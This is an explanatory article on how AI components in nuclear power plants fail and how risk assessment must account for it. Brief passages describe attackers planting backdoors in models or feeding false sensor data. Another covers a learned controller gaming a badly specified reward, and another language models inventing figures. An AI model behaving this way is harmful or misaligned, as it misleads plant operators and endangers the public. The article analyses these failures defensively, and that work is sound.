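# New failure modes from AI in nuclear power plants and how risk assessment and operator training must account for them

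## Nuclear risk assessment and the uses of AI in power plants

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms in a reactor core, boils water with the heat and drives a turbine with the steam. Stopping the chain reaction takes a few seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. Right after shutdown, the core gives off about 6 percent of its full power as heat, and an hour later it still gives off more than 1 percent. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage. Plant owners and regulators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often that might happen. A PRA calculates expected accident frequencies from chains of equipment failures and human errors. Many countries call it probabilistic safety assessment.

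Analysts base a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) on decades of records on pumps, valves, relays and the people who run them. They have no comparable record for AI components, which are parts of a plant system, such as neural networks, that learned their behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. These components can fail in ways that pumps and relays cannot, and a plant's PRA may contain no event for such a failure. As of October 2026, US plants use AI largely to process documents and maintenance data. Engineers' knowledge of AI in roles where failure would be more dangerous comes mostly from analysis, simulators and other industries.

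### Safety functions and layers of defence

A critical safety function is something a plant must maintain to prevent core damage or a release of radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear agency, lists three: control of the chain reaction, removal of heat from the fuel, and confinement of radioactive material. The US uses a more detailed set. After operators at Three Mile Island misread the state of the core in 1979 and cut back its emergency cooling water, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required control rooms to have a display showing the status of five functions: the chain reaction, core cooling, the soundness of the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, radioactivity, and conditions inside the containment building. Each function depends on simpler things, such as power to a pump or a correct water level reading.

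Designers protect the functions with several independent layers, an approach they call defence in depth. Careful design and maintenance keep disturbances rare. Control systems bring small disturbances back to normal, and if they fail, protection systems shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling. If the fuel still melts, the containment building and accident procedures limit how much radioactive material escapes, and emergency plans protect the people outside. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, applies the principle to AI: designers should never rely exclusively on one layer, however robust.

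Layers of protection back each other up only if they are independent. If two pumps rely on the same start signal and that signal fails, neither pump starts. Engineers call the failure of several supposedly independent components from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and it can account for most of the risk calculated in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

### One accident, worked through

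The example below uses a pressurised water reactor, the most common type. Hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The probabilities are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real plant.

The accident starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that sets off a sequence. Here it is a turbine trip, in which valves shut off the steam to the turbine, and the reactor trips too. Suppose this happens once a year. Analysts draw an event tree that starts from the trip and branches at each step that must succeed. The control rods must drop into the core. They almost always do, and analysts follow the rare exception in a separate tree. The steam generators must keep receiving water so that they can carry heat away from the core. Suppose the plant loses its main feedwater pumps in one trip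 out of ten. Auxiliary feedwater pumps should then start automatically. If they fail, the crew has perhaps half an hour to an hour to open relief valves on the reactor's own coolant system and pump cold water through the core, an operation called feed and bleed. If the crew does not do this, the branch ends in core damage.

Analysts estimate the probability that auxiliary feedwater fails by using a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose the system has two trains, either of which can supply enough water. A train fails if its pump does not start, a valve sticks, power is missing, or no start signal arrives. Because any one of these causes is enough to disable the train, analysts add their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. Suppose the sum is 1 in 100. The system fails only if both trains fail, so if the trains fail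 independently, analysts multiply the two probabilities and get 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 5 percent of train failures have a cause that disables both trains, such as a technician miscalibrating both start signals in the same way. Shared causes then contribute 5 in 10,000, which is most of the new total of about 6 in 10,000.

The crew's part enters the tree as a human failure event, the PRA's entry for a needed action left undone or a harmful action taken. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of PRA that identifies such events and estimates their probabilities from such things as the minutes available, the clarity of the instruments and how recently the crew practised. Suppose the crew fails to start feed and bleed in time on 2 occasions in 100. Leaving aside equipment failures during feed and bleed, the frequency of the whole sequence is:

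1 per year × 0.1 × 0.0006 × 0.02 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

That is a little more than once in a million years of operation. A full PRA repeats this calculation for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes, losses of outside power and many other events. Adding the frequencies of all sequences that end in a damaged core gives the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The sum leaves out any event that nobody thought of, and the omission can't be detected from the calculation itself.

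### Prescribed rules and learned behaviour

Plants have relied on automation for decades. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use the word for systems that perform a specific task by following predefined, prescriptive rules. Their example is the reactor protection system, which acts when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Operators can memorise its logic circuits and tell when one is malfunctioning. Many AI systems, however, give users little information about how the inputs led to an output.

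The regulators distinguish AI from autonomy, by which they mean the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A document search tool, for example, uses AI but has almost no autonomy. Engineers may also be able to build an autonomous system without AI.

Engineers can train a neural network to give early warning of wear in a cooling pump. They collect several years of readings of the motor current, the flow, the water temperature and the temperature of the pump's bearing. Software then repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network closely estimates the bearing temperature from the other readings. In service, a widening gap between the estimate and the measured temperature suggests a worn bearing. The engineers never specify what bearing temperature is normal at a given flow, so that relation exists only in the network's weights.

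Before using the network, the engineers test it on readings they held out of its training. The word "validation" can cause confusion here. Machine-learning specialists often use it for choosing between versions of a model by testing them on held-out data, whereas nuclear engineers use it for evidence that a finished system does its job in its intended setting. A model can score well on held-out readings and still perform poorly in the plant, because those readings usually come from the same equipment and the same years as the training data.

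Deployment connects the trained model to live data. Its developers may freeze the weights or let the model keep learning. Meanwhile, the plant changes as maintenance crews fit new parts and the river that supplies the cooling water warms. Regulators therefore want continuous monitoring of deployed models. They also note that retraining can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its latest data.

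The fault tree above needed a failure probability for each valve, pump and signal. But according to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, no method existed in 2024 to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They advise getting the reliability from the surrounding architecture, for example by letting conventional equipment limit what the AI can output, or by having an independent system of known reliability deal with the consequences when the AI fails.

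### Four regions of use

How much this matters depends on where the AI is used. The regulators' paper sorts uses of AI on a chart with four regions, by how badly a failure could affect safety or security and by how much the AI does without a person.

| Region | Effect of an AI failure | Human part | A plant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | People decide, with the AI's help | Searching technical documents |
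| Two | Minimal or none | People supervise, or stay out | Dropping turbine maintenance tasks automatically |
| Three | Could be significant | People can check the output before acting on it | Helping to design or maintain safety systems |
| Four | Could be significant | People may have no time to check | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

The uses listed for regions three and four come from the regulators. Document search is an obvious candidate for region one. The turbine entry adapts a case that the regulators discuss for regions one and two together. In that case, an AI system analyses maintenance data from the turbine and finds tasks that the plant could do less often. With less maintenance, the turbine has more unnecessary trips, each of which can trip the reactor and require the safety systems to respond. In the worked example, a rise from one turbine trip a year to two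 would double the frequency of the accident sequence, from 1.2 to 2.4 in a million years, even though the AI never touched a safety system. A label of "minimal impact" is therefore reliable only if the assessment has searched thoroughly for indirect effects. The regulators add that their chart does not cover how to quantify the risk.

Regions three and four differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. An engineer who uses AI to help design a safety system can spend weeks checking the result, and the danger is an error that the checks miss. A person might also be able to verify the output of an AI control algorithm, but perhaps not before the plant has responded to it. So in region four, either the AI has to work or something more reliable has to catch its failure.

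### What plants do with AI in late 2026

By October 2026, AI tools had been offered to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Most of these tools handle paperwork, which nuclear plants produce in huge quantities to demonstrate compliance and to record every problem and its repair.

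Diablo Canyon in California was the first US plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. A plant representative estimated in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) that staff were spending about 15,000 hours a year searching through databases, records and procedures. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, the startup that supplied the search tool, told the reporter that for now there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant".

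In August 2026 the same company opened a similar tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and two other industry bodies, to the whole North American fleet. One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from a library that includes NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). Another searches records of past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. NIVA's answers cite the source records so that users can check them. Atomic Canyon (2026) also plans a troubleshooting assistant that would guide users through technical questions, with a pilot due before the end of the year.

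AI also sorts condition reports, in which plant staff record anything wrong. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes a tool for this from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research laboratory. Experienced employees spend tens of hours reviewing reports that range from broken office chairs to leaking pipes. Sorting them with AI saves time, but a model that misclassifies a leak as a minor problem could delay an important repair.

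AI can also help inspect physical equipment. For example, a model trained on ultrasonic scans of welds can mark suspicious places for a qualified inspector to examine. Much of this work is still trials and data gathering. EPRI (2025) planned to record background noise, real cracking and the snapping of pencil leads, a standard way to imitate the sound of a crack, at its laboratories in Charlotte. EPRI was also applying language models to the thousands of defect reports that the NRC publishes as PDF files.

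The IEEE Spectrum report stresses that the language models from Atomic Canyon and from Nuclearn, a startup with more than 65 US partners, are supervised by humans and kept well away from plant operations. That seems right about access to the controls, but it understates a little how close some products on the market come to operations. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help engineers diagnose faults and tell nuisance alarms from real ones. The company says, without giving figures, that several plants already use it and that alarm response has become much faster. A product that shapes an engineer's judgement about a live alarm is closer to operations than a search engine for regulations is. If the alarm concerns a safety pump, the use starts to look like region three.

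The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises proposals to let language models help produce licensing documents. Those documents contain the argument that a plant is safe, so an error that reviewers miss could persist in the design.

### Proposals to let AI act

Real-time monitoring falls between reading documents and moving equipment, and research on this use of AI is further along than practice. Argonne National Laboratory has worked on pairing generative AI with diagnostic software to explain developing faults to operators, as Nuclear News reported in *Making AI fit for purpose* (2024). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to work through a use case for AI monitoring and published the results in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

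Researchers have also used a learned model to help control a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes work with two universities on PUR-1, a very small, low-power reactor at Purdue University. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely through a conventional digital control loop. It then made the loop more autonomous with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, as the regulators recommend for AI whose failure probability is unknown. PUR-1 produces far too little decay heat to melt its fuel, so the result shows that such a loop can work but gives little idea of the consequences if one failed at a commercial plant.

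China's plans for AI in nuclear power go furthest. Zhang (2026) reported in *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* that the Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a road map in July 2026 for building AI into every stage of an accelerator-driven reactor system called ADANES. The core of such a reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. An accelerator fires a beam at a target, which releases neutrons that keep the reactions going. Without the beam the chain reaction dies away, but decay heat remains.

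The plan has four groups of uses, according to 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026), a short notice relaying a report by China's state broadcaster. They are fast simulation for designers, early warning of faults, digital assessment of nuclear safety, and intelligent control meant to keep the accelerator's beam steady over long periods. Because the beam drives the core in ADANES, a fault in beam control would also disturb the reactor.

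The institute claims that it has resolved the conflict between opaque AI and an industry with no tolerance for failure by combining data, physical models and expert experience, but it has no operating plant to support this claim. Its test facility, CiADS, is still under construction, and the institute expects to carry out engineering verification and demonstration before industrial use. *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (孙 and 郑, 2026), a China News Service report, lists five layers in the design, including continual learning. The model running a plant some years later may therefore differ from the one engineers verify at CiADS.

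## How AI components fail

A neural network can fail even when its hardware works and every line of its code is correct. By contrast, a pump fails when a part breaks, wears out or loses power, and conventional software fails when it contains a wrong instruction, which an engineer can find and correct.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, says that the problems with AI components begin with their specification. Engineers normally approve a safety system by comparing it with a complete description of what it should do for every input. Nobody can usually write that description for an AI component, and if someone could, ordinary software would probably do the job. Developers instead state the task broadly, such as recognising people in an image, and the training examples serve as the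 rest of the specification. If the examples include no people in protective suits, nobody has specified what the component should do when it encounters one.

### Pathologies, causes and symptoms

Adelard calls an unwanted AI behaviour a "pathology", because it is hard to speak of an error where nobody defined the right answer. Its examples include invented content, confirmation bias and data drift. The cause of a pathology is a gap in development or checking that left a problem in the algorithm, the data or the surrounding software. A pathology may have symptoms in the output or on the user's screen. It can lead to an AI error, which can make the wider system fail.

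The network that estimates the temperature of a cooling pump's bearing illustrates this chain. Suppose its developers had no readings from a new type of bearing (the cause). Once the plant fits such a bearing, the network's estimates become inaccurate (the pathology). The symptom is a wide gap between estimated and measured temperatures that lasts for weeks. The crew might then shut down a healthy pump because of missing data.

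Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of several categories, can lean towards a wrong category because it relies on the wrong features, but it does not invent documents. Some pathologies have no symptom that a user could notice, as when a wrong answer looks highly plausible.

The scheme is looser than the failure tables engineers keep for valves and relays. For instance, Adelard classes data drift as a pathology, but it could equally be called a cause. Adelard expects more pathologies to emerge as the technology spreads and recommends research to collect them. The seven failures below are a working list, and analysts should expect to add to it.

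### Confident error on unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the component's training data. A classifier can identify faults in reactor coolant pumps, which push water through the core, from sensor readings of shaft vibration. Suppose developers trained one on four conditions: normal running, an unbalanced shaft, a mild sideways load on the shaft, and a heavy sideways load.

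The network computes a score for each condition. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z₁ to z₄ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

Now the shaft becomes misaligned, a fault missing from the training data. The network still computes four scores, say 2 for normal running, 6 for unbalance and 1 for each sideways load. Softmax converts the 6 into a probability of 97 percent. Because the four probabilities always add up to 100 percent, none is left for a fault outside the training data. The engineer sees a diagnosis of unbalance at 97 percent and may order the wrong repair.

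A broken vibration sensor often produces a flat or off-scale signal that reveals the fault. A programmer writing diagnostic rules by hand would probably include a case for signals that match none of them, but an ordinary classifier has no such case unless its developers add one.

In *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested ways to let a classifier answer "unknown". They trained classifiers on 800 simulated vibration samples from the four conditions above, then tested them on 2,000 samples that included three untrained faults. The simplest method rejected any diagnosis whose probability fell below a threshold. It was right in at most 77 percent of cases, counting "unknown" as the right answer for untrained faults. A method that checked how well the network could reconstruct each signal from what it had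 learned about a given fault reached 99.7 percent. On measurements from a laboratory bearing rig, the threshold method reached at most 86 percent and the reconstruction method 99 percent.

That is encouraging, but the test faults were fairly similar to ones the team had already used. Before the simulated test, the team tuned the methods on other untrained faults, including oil whirl, an unstable motion of the shaft in its bearing. Two of the three faults in the final test combined oil whirl with unbalance, which the classifier had been trained on. A real pump could develop faults that are less like those used in training and tuning.

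Familiar faults also become harder to diagnose when the plant runs in an unusual way. *Progress and challenges in the application of soft sensing technology* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares deep-learning models for nuclear pumps. A basic network reached a top accuracy of 87.2 percent, which fell by 12.5 percent when operating conditions were disturbed. The best design reached 99.5 percent and fell by 2.1 percent. The figures come from separate studies, so differences in the data may explain part of the gap.

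Developers can also design a neural network to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes a Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of likely answers, that provided these estimates and also improved accuracy. The estimates can help an engineer decide which diagnoses to check first. Adelard warns, however, that a confidence value is at best an approximation, and that nobody should treat it as a probability or base a reliability calculation on it.

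### Drift after the plant changes

Drift is the growing mismatch between a trained model and a plant that has changed since developers collected the training data. Suppose maintenance staff fit the cooling pump with a bearing that normally runs 3°C cooler than the old one. The network still receives accurate readings of motor current, flow and water temperature, but its weights represent the old bearing, so its estimate of the bearing temperature is 3°C too high. If the alarm sounds when the measured temperature exceeds the estimate by 5°C, the new bearing must now heat up to 8°C above its normal temperature to trigger it.

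A change in the other direction causes false alarms, which are visible, though a crew may learn to ignore them. In both cases, the AI component has not worn out or broken. Fixed setpoints in conventional software can also go out of date, but an engineer can look them up and recalculate them. An engineer can't do this with the network because no single weight represents the bearing's normal temperature.

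In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) measured what happens to a learned model when equipment and operation change. Their laboratory loop had the main parts of a pressurised water reactor, including a vessel, steam generator and pressuriser, but heaters supplied the power. They trained seven types of model on records of normal operation, a power reduction and a station blackout, in which a plant loses its alternating-current power. They chose the type that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on records left out of its training, and froze its weights.

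The model used 60 seconds of readings from 105 channels to forecast the next 10 seconds of 77 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. The researchers then tested it on two transients that were not in its training data. In one, they added a heat pipe, which carries heat away without a pump, to the upper part of the vessel. In the other, they kept the hardware the same but used a new schedule of power and flow.

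The model's mean absolute error was 2.91 on its training records and 7.06 on the unseen transients, where it exceeded the team's warning threshold of 5 about 57 percent of the time. These figures average errors in temperature, pressure and flow, so they have no single physical unit. Comparing them somewhat exaggerates the harm, because almost any model does better on its training data than on new data. The test also covered only two transients, and the results varied a great deal between them. Still, during the heat-pipe run, the forecasts drifted away from several measured temperatures and flows, but the model kept producing them at every step.

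The experiment tested forecasting, and a forecasting error does not by itself move a valve. But the experiment was closer to plant conditions than most of the evidence, because the researchers used a real loop and changed its hardware.

### Learned shortcuts

A learned shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In a medical example from Adelard, developers want a model to find anomalies in X-ray images, but most of the positive examples come from one hospital, so the model learns to detect the hospital's name printed on the image.

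Something similar could happen with ultrasonic scans of welds. Cracked welds are rare in service, so a developer might take most of the cracked examples from laboratory samples and most of the sound ones from plants. If the laboratory used a different probe, the network could reduce its training error by detecting that probe's background noise instead of cracks. It would then mark nothing on a scan of a real crack made with the plant's own probe, and the inspector would see a scan like hundreds of others from sound welds.

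Adelard discusses such cases under overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, including the noise. The usual defence is to test on held-out data, but that works poorly here because the held-out scans come from the same two probes, so the network can use the shortcut to score well on them too. In conventional software, a programmer would have had to write an instruction to look for probe noise, and a reviewer would probably have asked why. The network learned the shortcut from its training data, so a review of the code will not find it.

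### Faulty and manipulated sensors

Suppose a steam generator's water level sensor sticks at its normal value while the real level falls. A network that diagnoses accidents takes in that reading along with thirty others. Most of the others suggest a loss of feedwater, but the level reading suggests normal operation. The network combines them all and may report a less serious fault, or none. The operator sees a stable level and may think the network's diagnosis confirms it, although both depend on the same faulty sensor.

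Conventional software also gives wrong answers when its sensors are wrong, but an engineer can trace which outputs use a given reading and work out the effect of an error. In a neural network, the influence of one reading can depend on the values of all the others. Noise also makes faults harder to identify. *An Intelligent Hierarchical Framework for Efficient Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, by Tonday Rodriguez, Perry and colleagues, uses a simulated reactor that can develop 17 faults. Several faults can affect the same parts of a plant in similar ways, and noise obscures the differences.

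*Plasma Confinement State Classification via FPP Relevant Microwave Diagnostics* (2025), a fusion study, tested a model that classified the state of the plasma using fewer and fewer sensor channels. The model stayed accurate until about 15 channels remained, but below that its accuracy fell sharply. Fission plants have different sensors, but a similar drop would be difficult for an operator to anticipate, because an AI component might lose several sensors without any decline in performance and then fail when it loses the next one.

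*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model tolerates sensor failures. The researchers train models on clean data, then set some readings or whole channels to zero. For each type of failure, they divide the error on clean data by the error on corrupted data, then average the results. A score of 1 means the failures had no effect. But the average can hide a bad case. If five failures leave the error unchanged and a sixth multiplies it by ten, the score is still 0.85.

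An attacker can choose false readings that look normal. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes tests of whether a learned detector would notice such readings, using about 265,000 seconds of operating data from the PUR-1 research reactor. The researchers inserted false data into one, two or five signals. They also included nine genuine start-ups and power increases, because a detector can mistake a fast but harmless change for an attack.

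Attackers may not need access to the sensors if they can plant a backdoor in the model. Adelard notes that many commercial products are built on models trained by outside companies, often with little information available about the training data. A backdoor in such a model, whether planted or accidental, could make it malfunction only under particular circumstances.

### Changed behaviour after retraining

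Retraining a model to correct drift or known mistakes can introduce new mistakes. For example, staff might complain that a model that sorts a plant's condition reports by importance ranks broken office chairs too highly. The developers add corrected examples and retrain the model, which adjusts weights throughout the network, including those it uses for other kinds of report. The new version puts the chairs at the bottom of the list, but it may also put reports of white deposits around a valve there, which the old version ranked correctly. Such deposits can be dried boric acid from leaking reactor coolant. The new version still looks like an improvement to the staff because it fixed the problem they complained about.

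When programmers patch conventional software, they can usually work out which functions the change affects and concentrate their tests there. Adelard says that developers can predict the effect of a change in this way only for the simplest learned models. Even the order of the training data can make a significant difference. Adelard concludes that any change to the training process will probably require developers to revalidate the model completely.

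Lim and colleagues tested several ways of updating their frozen model as new data arrived from the loop. They warn that aggressive updating can amplify sensor faults or make the model lose what it learned about earlier conditions, so they let a new version take over only if it passed fixed tests on both recent and older data. Rule-based updates reduced the mean error on the unseen transients from 7.06 to 6.54. Periodically retraining alternative models in the background reduced it only to 6.96. Adding AI agents that reviewed every step and recommended updates gave the lowest error, 5.72, though these updates still had to pass the fixed tests.

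The updated models also did better on the original training records, with a mean error of 1.96 instead of 2.91. Retraining under strict rules therefore need not make a model less accurate on earlier data. But the updated models did worse on some channels, which the average does not show, and it matters to a plant which channels those are. This problem arises with every update to a component that keeps learning in service. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that all possible changes would be safe, which is a difficulty for the continual learning in the Chinese ADANES road map.

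### A badly specified reward

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the power-control loop at PUR-1, depends on a reward that developers write as a formula. Researchers have also studied it for load-following, in which a reactor raises and lowers its power to match demand on the grid. A simple reward at each time step might be:

reward = −(actual power − demanded power)²

The highest possible reward is zero, when power matches demand exactly. Because the formula does not include control rod movement, a controller that moves the rods constantly scores better than one that moves them less if it matches demand slightly more closely. The controller takes in readings of power and demand and outputs a stream of small rod movements. The operator sees excellent tracking, and the problem appears later, when the mechanisms that drive the rods wear out early.

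Developers can subtract a penalty for each movement, but they must choose its size. If it is too small, the rods still move constantly, and if it is too large, the controller lets the power drift from its target. Everything else that matters to the plant, such as uneven power across the core, needs its own term or a hard limit. A controller that fails in these ways is doing exactly what its developers specified, so the mistake is in the specification.

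Adelard describes the evidence for this failure as many anecdotal stories, so how often it would occur in a reactor controller is unknown. Adelard also points out that a controller may reach its goal by an unexpected route, and that its first moves can look like a malfunction. An operator may then interrupt a sound plan or, after seeing several odd but harmless plans, fail to interrupt a bad one.

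A controller trained with a good reward can still fail in other ways. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) argues that a reactor controller is correct only if its actions have the right physical consequences over time, however plausible each action looks. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers trained a fusion machine's controller in simulation, varying the plasma conditions and adding artificial sensor noise. Outside the range of conditions used in training, the controller could still run, but less precisely.

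### Invented content from a language model

When a maintenance technician asks a document assistant how tightly to fasten the bolts on a feedwater pump, the software finds relevant pages and passes them to a language model with the question. The model builds its answer piece by piece from likely continuations of the text, so it can produce a number followed by "newton metres" even if none of the pages gives the figure. The technician then receives a fluent sentence with a believable value, perhaps with a reference to a real manual that does not contain it.

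A conventional database search would have returned nothing, or a document the technician could see was the wrong one. According to Adelard, developers cannot generally eliminate invented content from language models, so the wider system has to catch it. Its report adds that fluent language leads people to think a model understands the plant when it does not. Links to source records, like those in the NIVA assistant, help if the technician opens them, but they are less useful when the model has left something out of its summary, such as a warning.

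### Why the failures are often silent

Plant staff notice many equipment failures because something stops working. For example, a pump loses flow, a relay does not close, or a computer freezes and a watchdog timer raises an alarm. A neural network performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and it finishes them on time whether the result is right or wrong. Self-tests can confirm that the processor works and the weights are intact, but not that an output, such as a bearing temperature of 60°C, is correct.

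Wrong outputs also tend to look normal, since training rewards outputs that resemble the examples. An absurd value would be safer because someone would question it. Operators often have no correct answer to compare the output with, particularly when the component does something that neither people nor conventional software could do before.

Plants run normally most of the time, so real operating data contain few accidents or sensor failures. Adelard expects surprising behaviour to be more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, including those produced when other equipment fails. A component may therefore work well for years and then go wrong during an accident, when the crew needs it most.

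When a model forecasts over many steps, a small error can grow without any outward sign. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to imitate MAAP, an established but slower program that simulates reactor accidents. The data came from 11,000 simulations in which a reactor of a South Korean design lost the system that cools its pumps and other equipment. The model forecast 72 hours in 864 five-minute steps. Each forecast became part of the input for the next, so errors could accumulate.

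The team held back 1,100 of the simulations for testing. The model's median score on these was 0.947, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to MAAP and 0 is the score of a flat line at the average value. In about 3.8 percent of them, the forecast failed outright, scoring below 0. A user who knew only the median would have had little reason to suspect these failures. They occurred within a single type of accident at a single plant design, even though the model received the correct times at which pumps and valves operated.

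### Why tests cannot list the triggers

A component that takes in 20 readings, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible combinations of inputs. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years, and real components have more readings and finer scales.

Engineers don't need to try every input to conventional software, even when it has as many possible inputs as a learned model. If a program trips the reactor above a certain pressure, they test just below and just above the limit, and the code gives them good reason to expect the same behaviour further away. This reasoning fails for learned models. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier report for the British regulator, ONR, illustrates why with a drawing of two defects that lie between test cases and go undetected. Adelard's newer report adds that defects can lie far from any boundary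 an engineer would think to test.

Tests on random samples can still show roughly how often a component fails. If 3,000 random cases produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. But this bound applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the sample, and data held out for testing usually have the same gaps as the training data.

Jeong and colleagues could identify risky forecasts without listing their triggers, by measuring how far each forecast strayed from the training data. With a strict cut-off, none of the forecasts they accepted failed outright, but they accepted only 37 percent and sent the rest to the slower program. That trade-off may be worthwhile for analysis in an office, but control room operators may not have time to wait for the slower program during an accident.

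### Are these just software faults?

Many of the ways AI components fail are familiar from conventional software. A trained network is a program, and if its weights stay fixed, the same input produces the same output. Bad sensor data, outdated settings, wrong requirements and patches that break something else all caused problems in the industry long before neural networks. According to Adelard, failures of AI components are in principle systematic, as software faults are, so two channels running the same network would make the same mistake.

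Some failures of AI products are ordinary software faults. If a program passes temperatures in Fahrenheit to a network trained on Celsius, or swaps two sensor channels, engineers can correct the code. A badly specified reward is a requirements error, and a faulty sensor gives bad data to any program that relies on it. The nuclear industry's existing reviews and tests remain useful for these failures. Drift resembles a stale setpoint, and changed behaviour after retraining resembles a faulty patch, but the usual remedies are weaker because engineers cannot read the outdated value in the weights or confine a repair to one function.

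The objection fails for confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, learned shortcuts and invented content, because these cases involve no wrong instruction to find. The program calculates correctly, but it learned a wrong relation or lacked the data to learn the right one. Adelard suggests treating such failures as random in practice, because nobody can describe in advance the inputs that cause them. Repairs are also harder to verify. An engineer who corrects a wrong limit in a protection program can show from the code that the fault is gone, but one who retrains a network can show only that it now gives the right answer on the cases tested.

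## How one AI fault can defeat several layers of protection

A wrong output from an AI component can cause harm only after it changes a valve's position, a person's decision or a work schedule. Which of these routes it takes determines how soon the harm appears and which layers of protection can still stop it.

### Routes from a wrong output to the plant

An AI fault affects the plant most directly when the AI controls equipment. Suppose a learned controller sets the valves that supply water to the steam generators and underestimates the flow the generators need. The water level falls within minutes, and the protection system trips the reactor. The AI component has caused an initiating event, and the auxiliary feedwater pumps and the crew must respond.

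Evidence on learned reactor controllers comes mostly from simulation. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* defines a severe failure as one in which the reactor's final power misses its target by more than 10 percent. As the researchers scaled up their model, severe failures fell from 576 to 4 when it moved a single bank (group) of control rods, but it still had trouble coordinating two banks.

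Wrong advice from an AI affects the plant through the crew's actions. In the accident analyzed earlier, the crew must start feed and bleed soon after auxiliary feedwater fails. If an AI assistant wrongly reports that the feedwater pumps are recovering, the crew may wait too long. The AI fault weakens the last step that could prevent core damage, even though it did not start the accident.

A missed diagnosis may have no visible effect for weeks. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) lists three ways a detector can fail: it does not recognise a hazard, puts it in the wrong category, or recognises it but sends no alarm. Suppose a model that monitors the two auxiliary feedwater pumps misses a seized bearing in one of them. Until someone tests that pump, the plant depends on the other, so the probability that auxiliary feedwater fails rises from 6 in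 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If the model misses the same fault in both pumps, the system is certain to fail. While that condition lasts, the accident sequence has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per year, twenty times the NRC's benchmark for all accidents together. Regular pump tests limit how long such a fault goes unnoticed, unless the plant also uses an AI tool to set how often they are run.

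### A maintenance tool that causes reactor trips

An AI fault takes longest to defeat several layers of protection when it acts through maintenance. In the turbine example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, the AI system used to find maintenance work to cut is not connected to any controls.

The regulators do not say how such a tool might go wrong, but it could recommend too little maintenance. Suppose crews open a steam valve every 18 months, clean it, and almost never find a fault. The tool recommends opening it every 36 months, and the plant agrees. But the records contain no information about the valve's condition 30 months after a cleaning, because crews cleaned it every 18 months. Deposits build up, the valve closes when it should not, and the turbine trips. The reactor trips too, and the safety systems have to remove the decay heat.

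The plant now breaks what the regulators call a key safety principle, that reactor protection systems should not be unduly stressed. The regulators warn that existing engineering practices may not highlight this kind of secondary effect. Each step looks harmless, since the turbine is not safety equipment and the tool only gives recommendations, which people approve.

Plant staff would probably take years to notice a rise in turbine trips. A turbine that trips once a year on average will, by chance alone, trip two or more times in about one year out of four, so a single bad year is weak evidence of an increase. Even six or more trips in three years, at least double the old rate, would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time.

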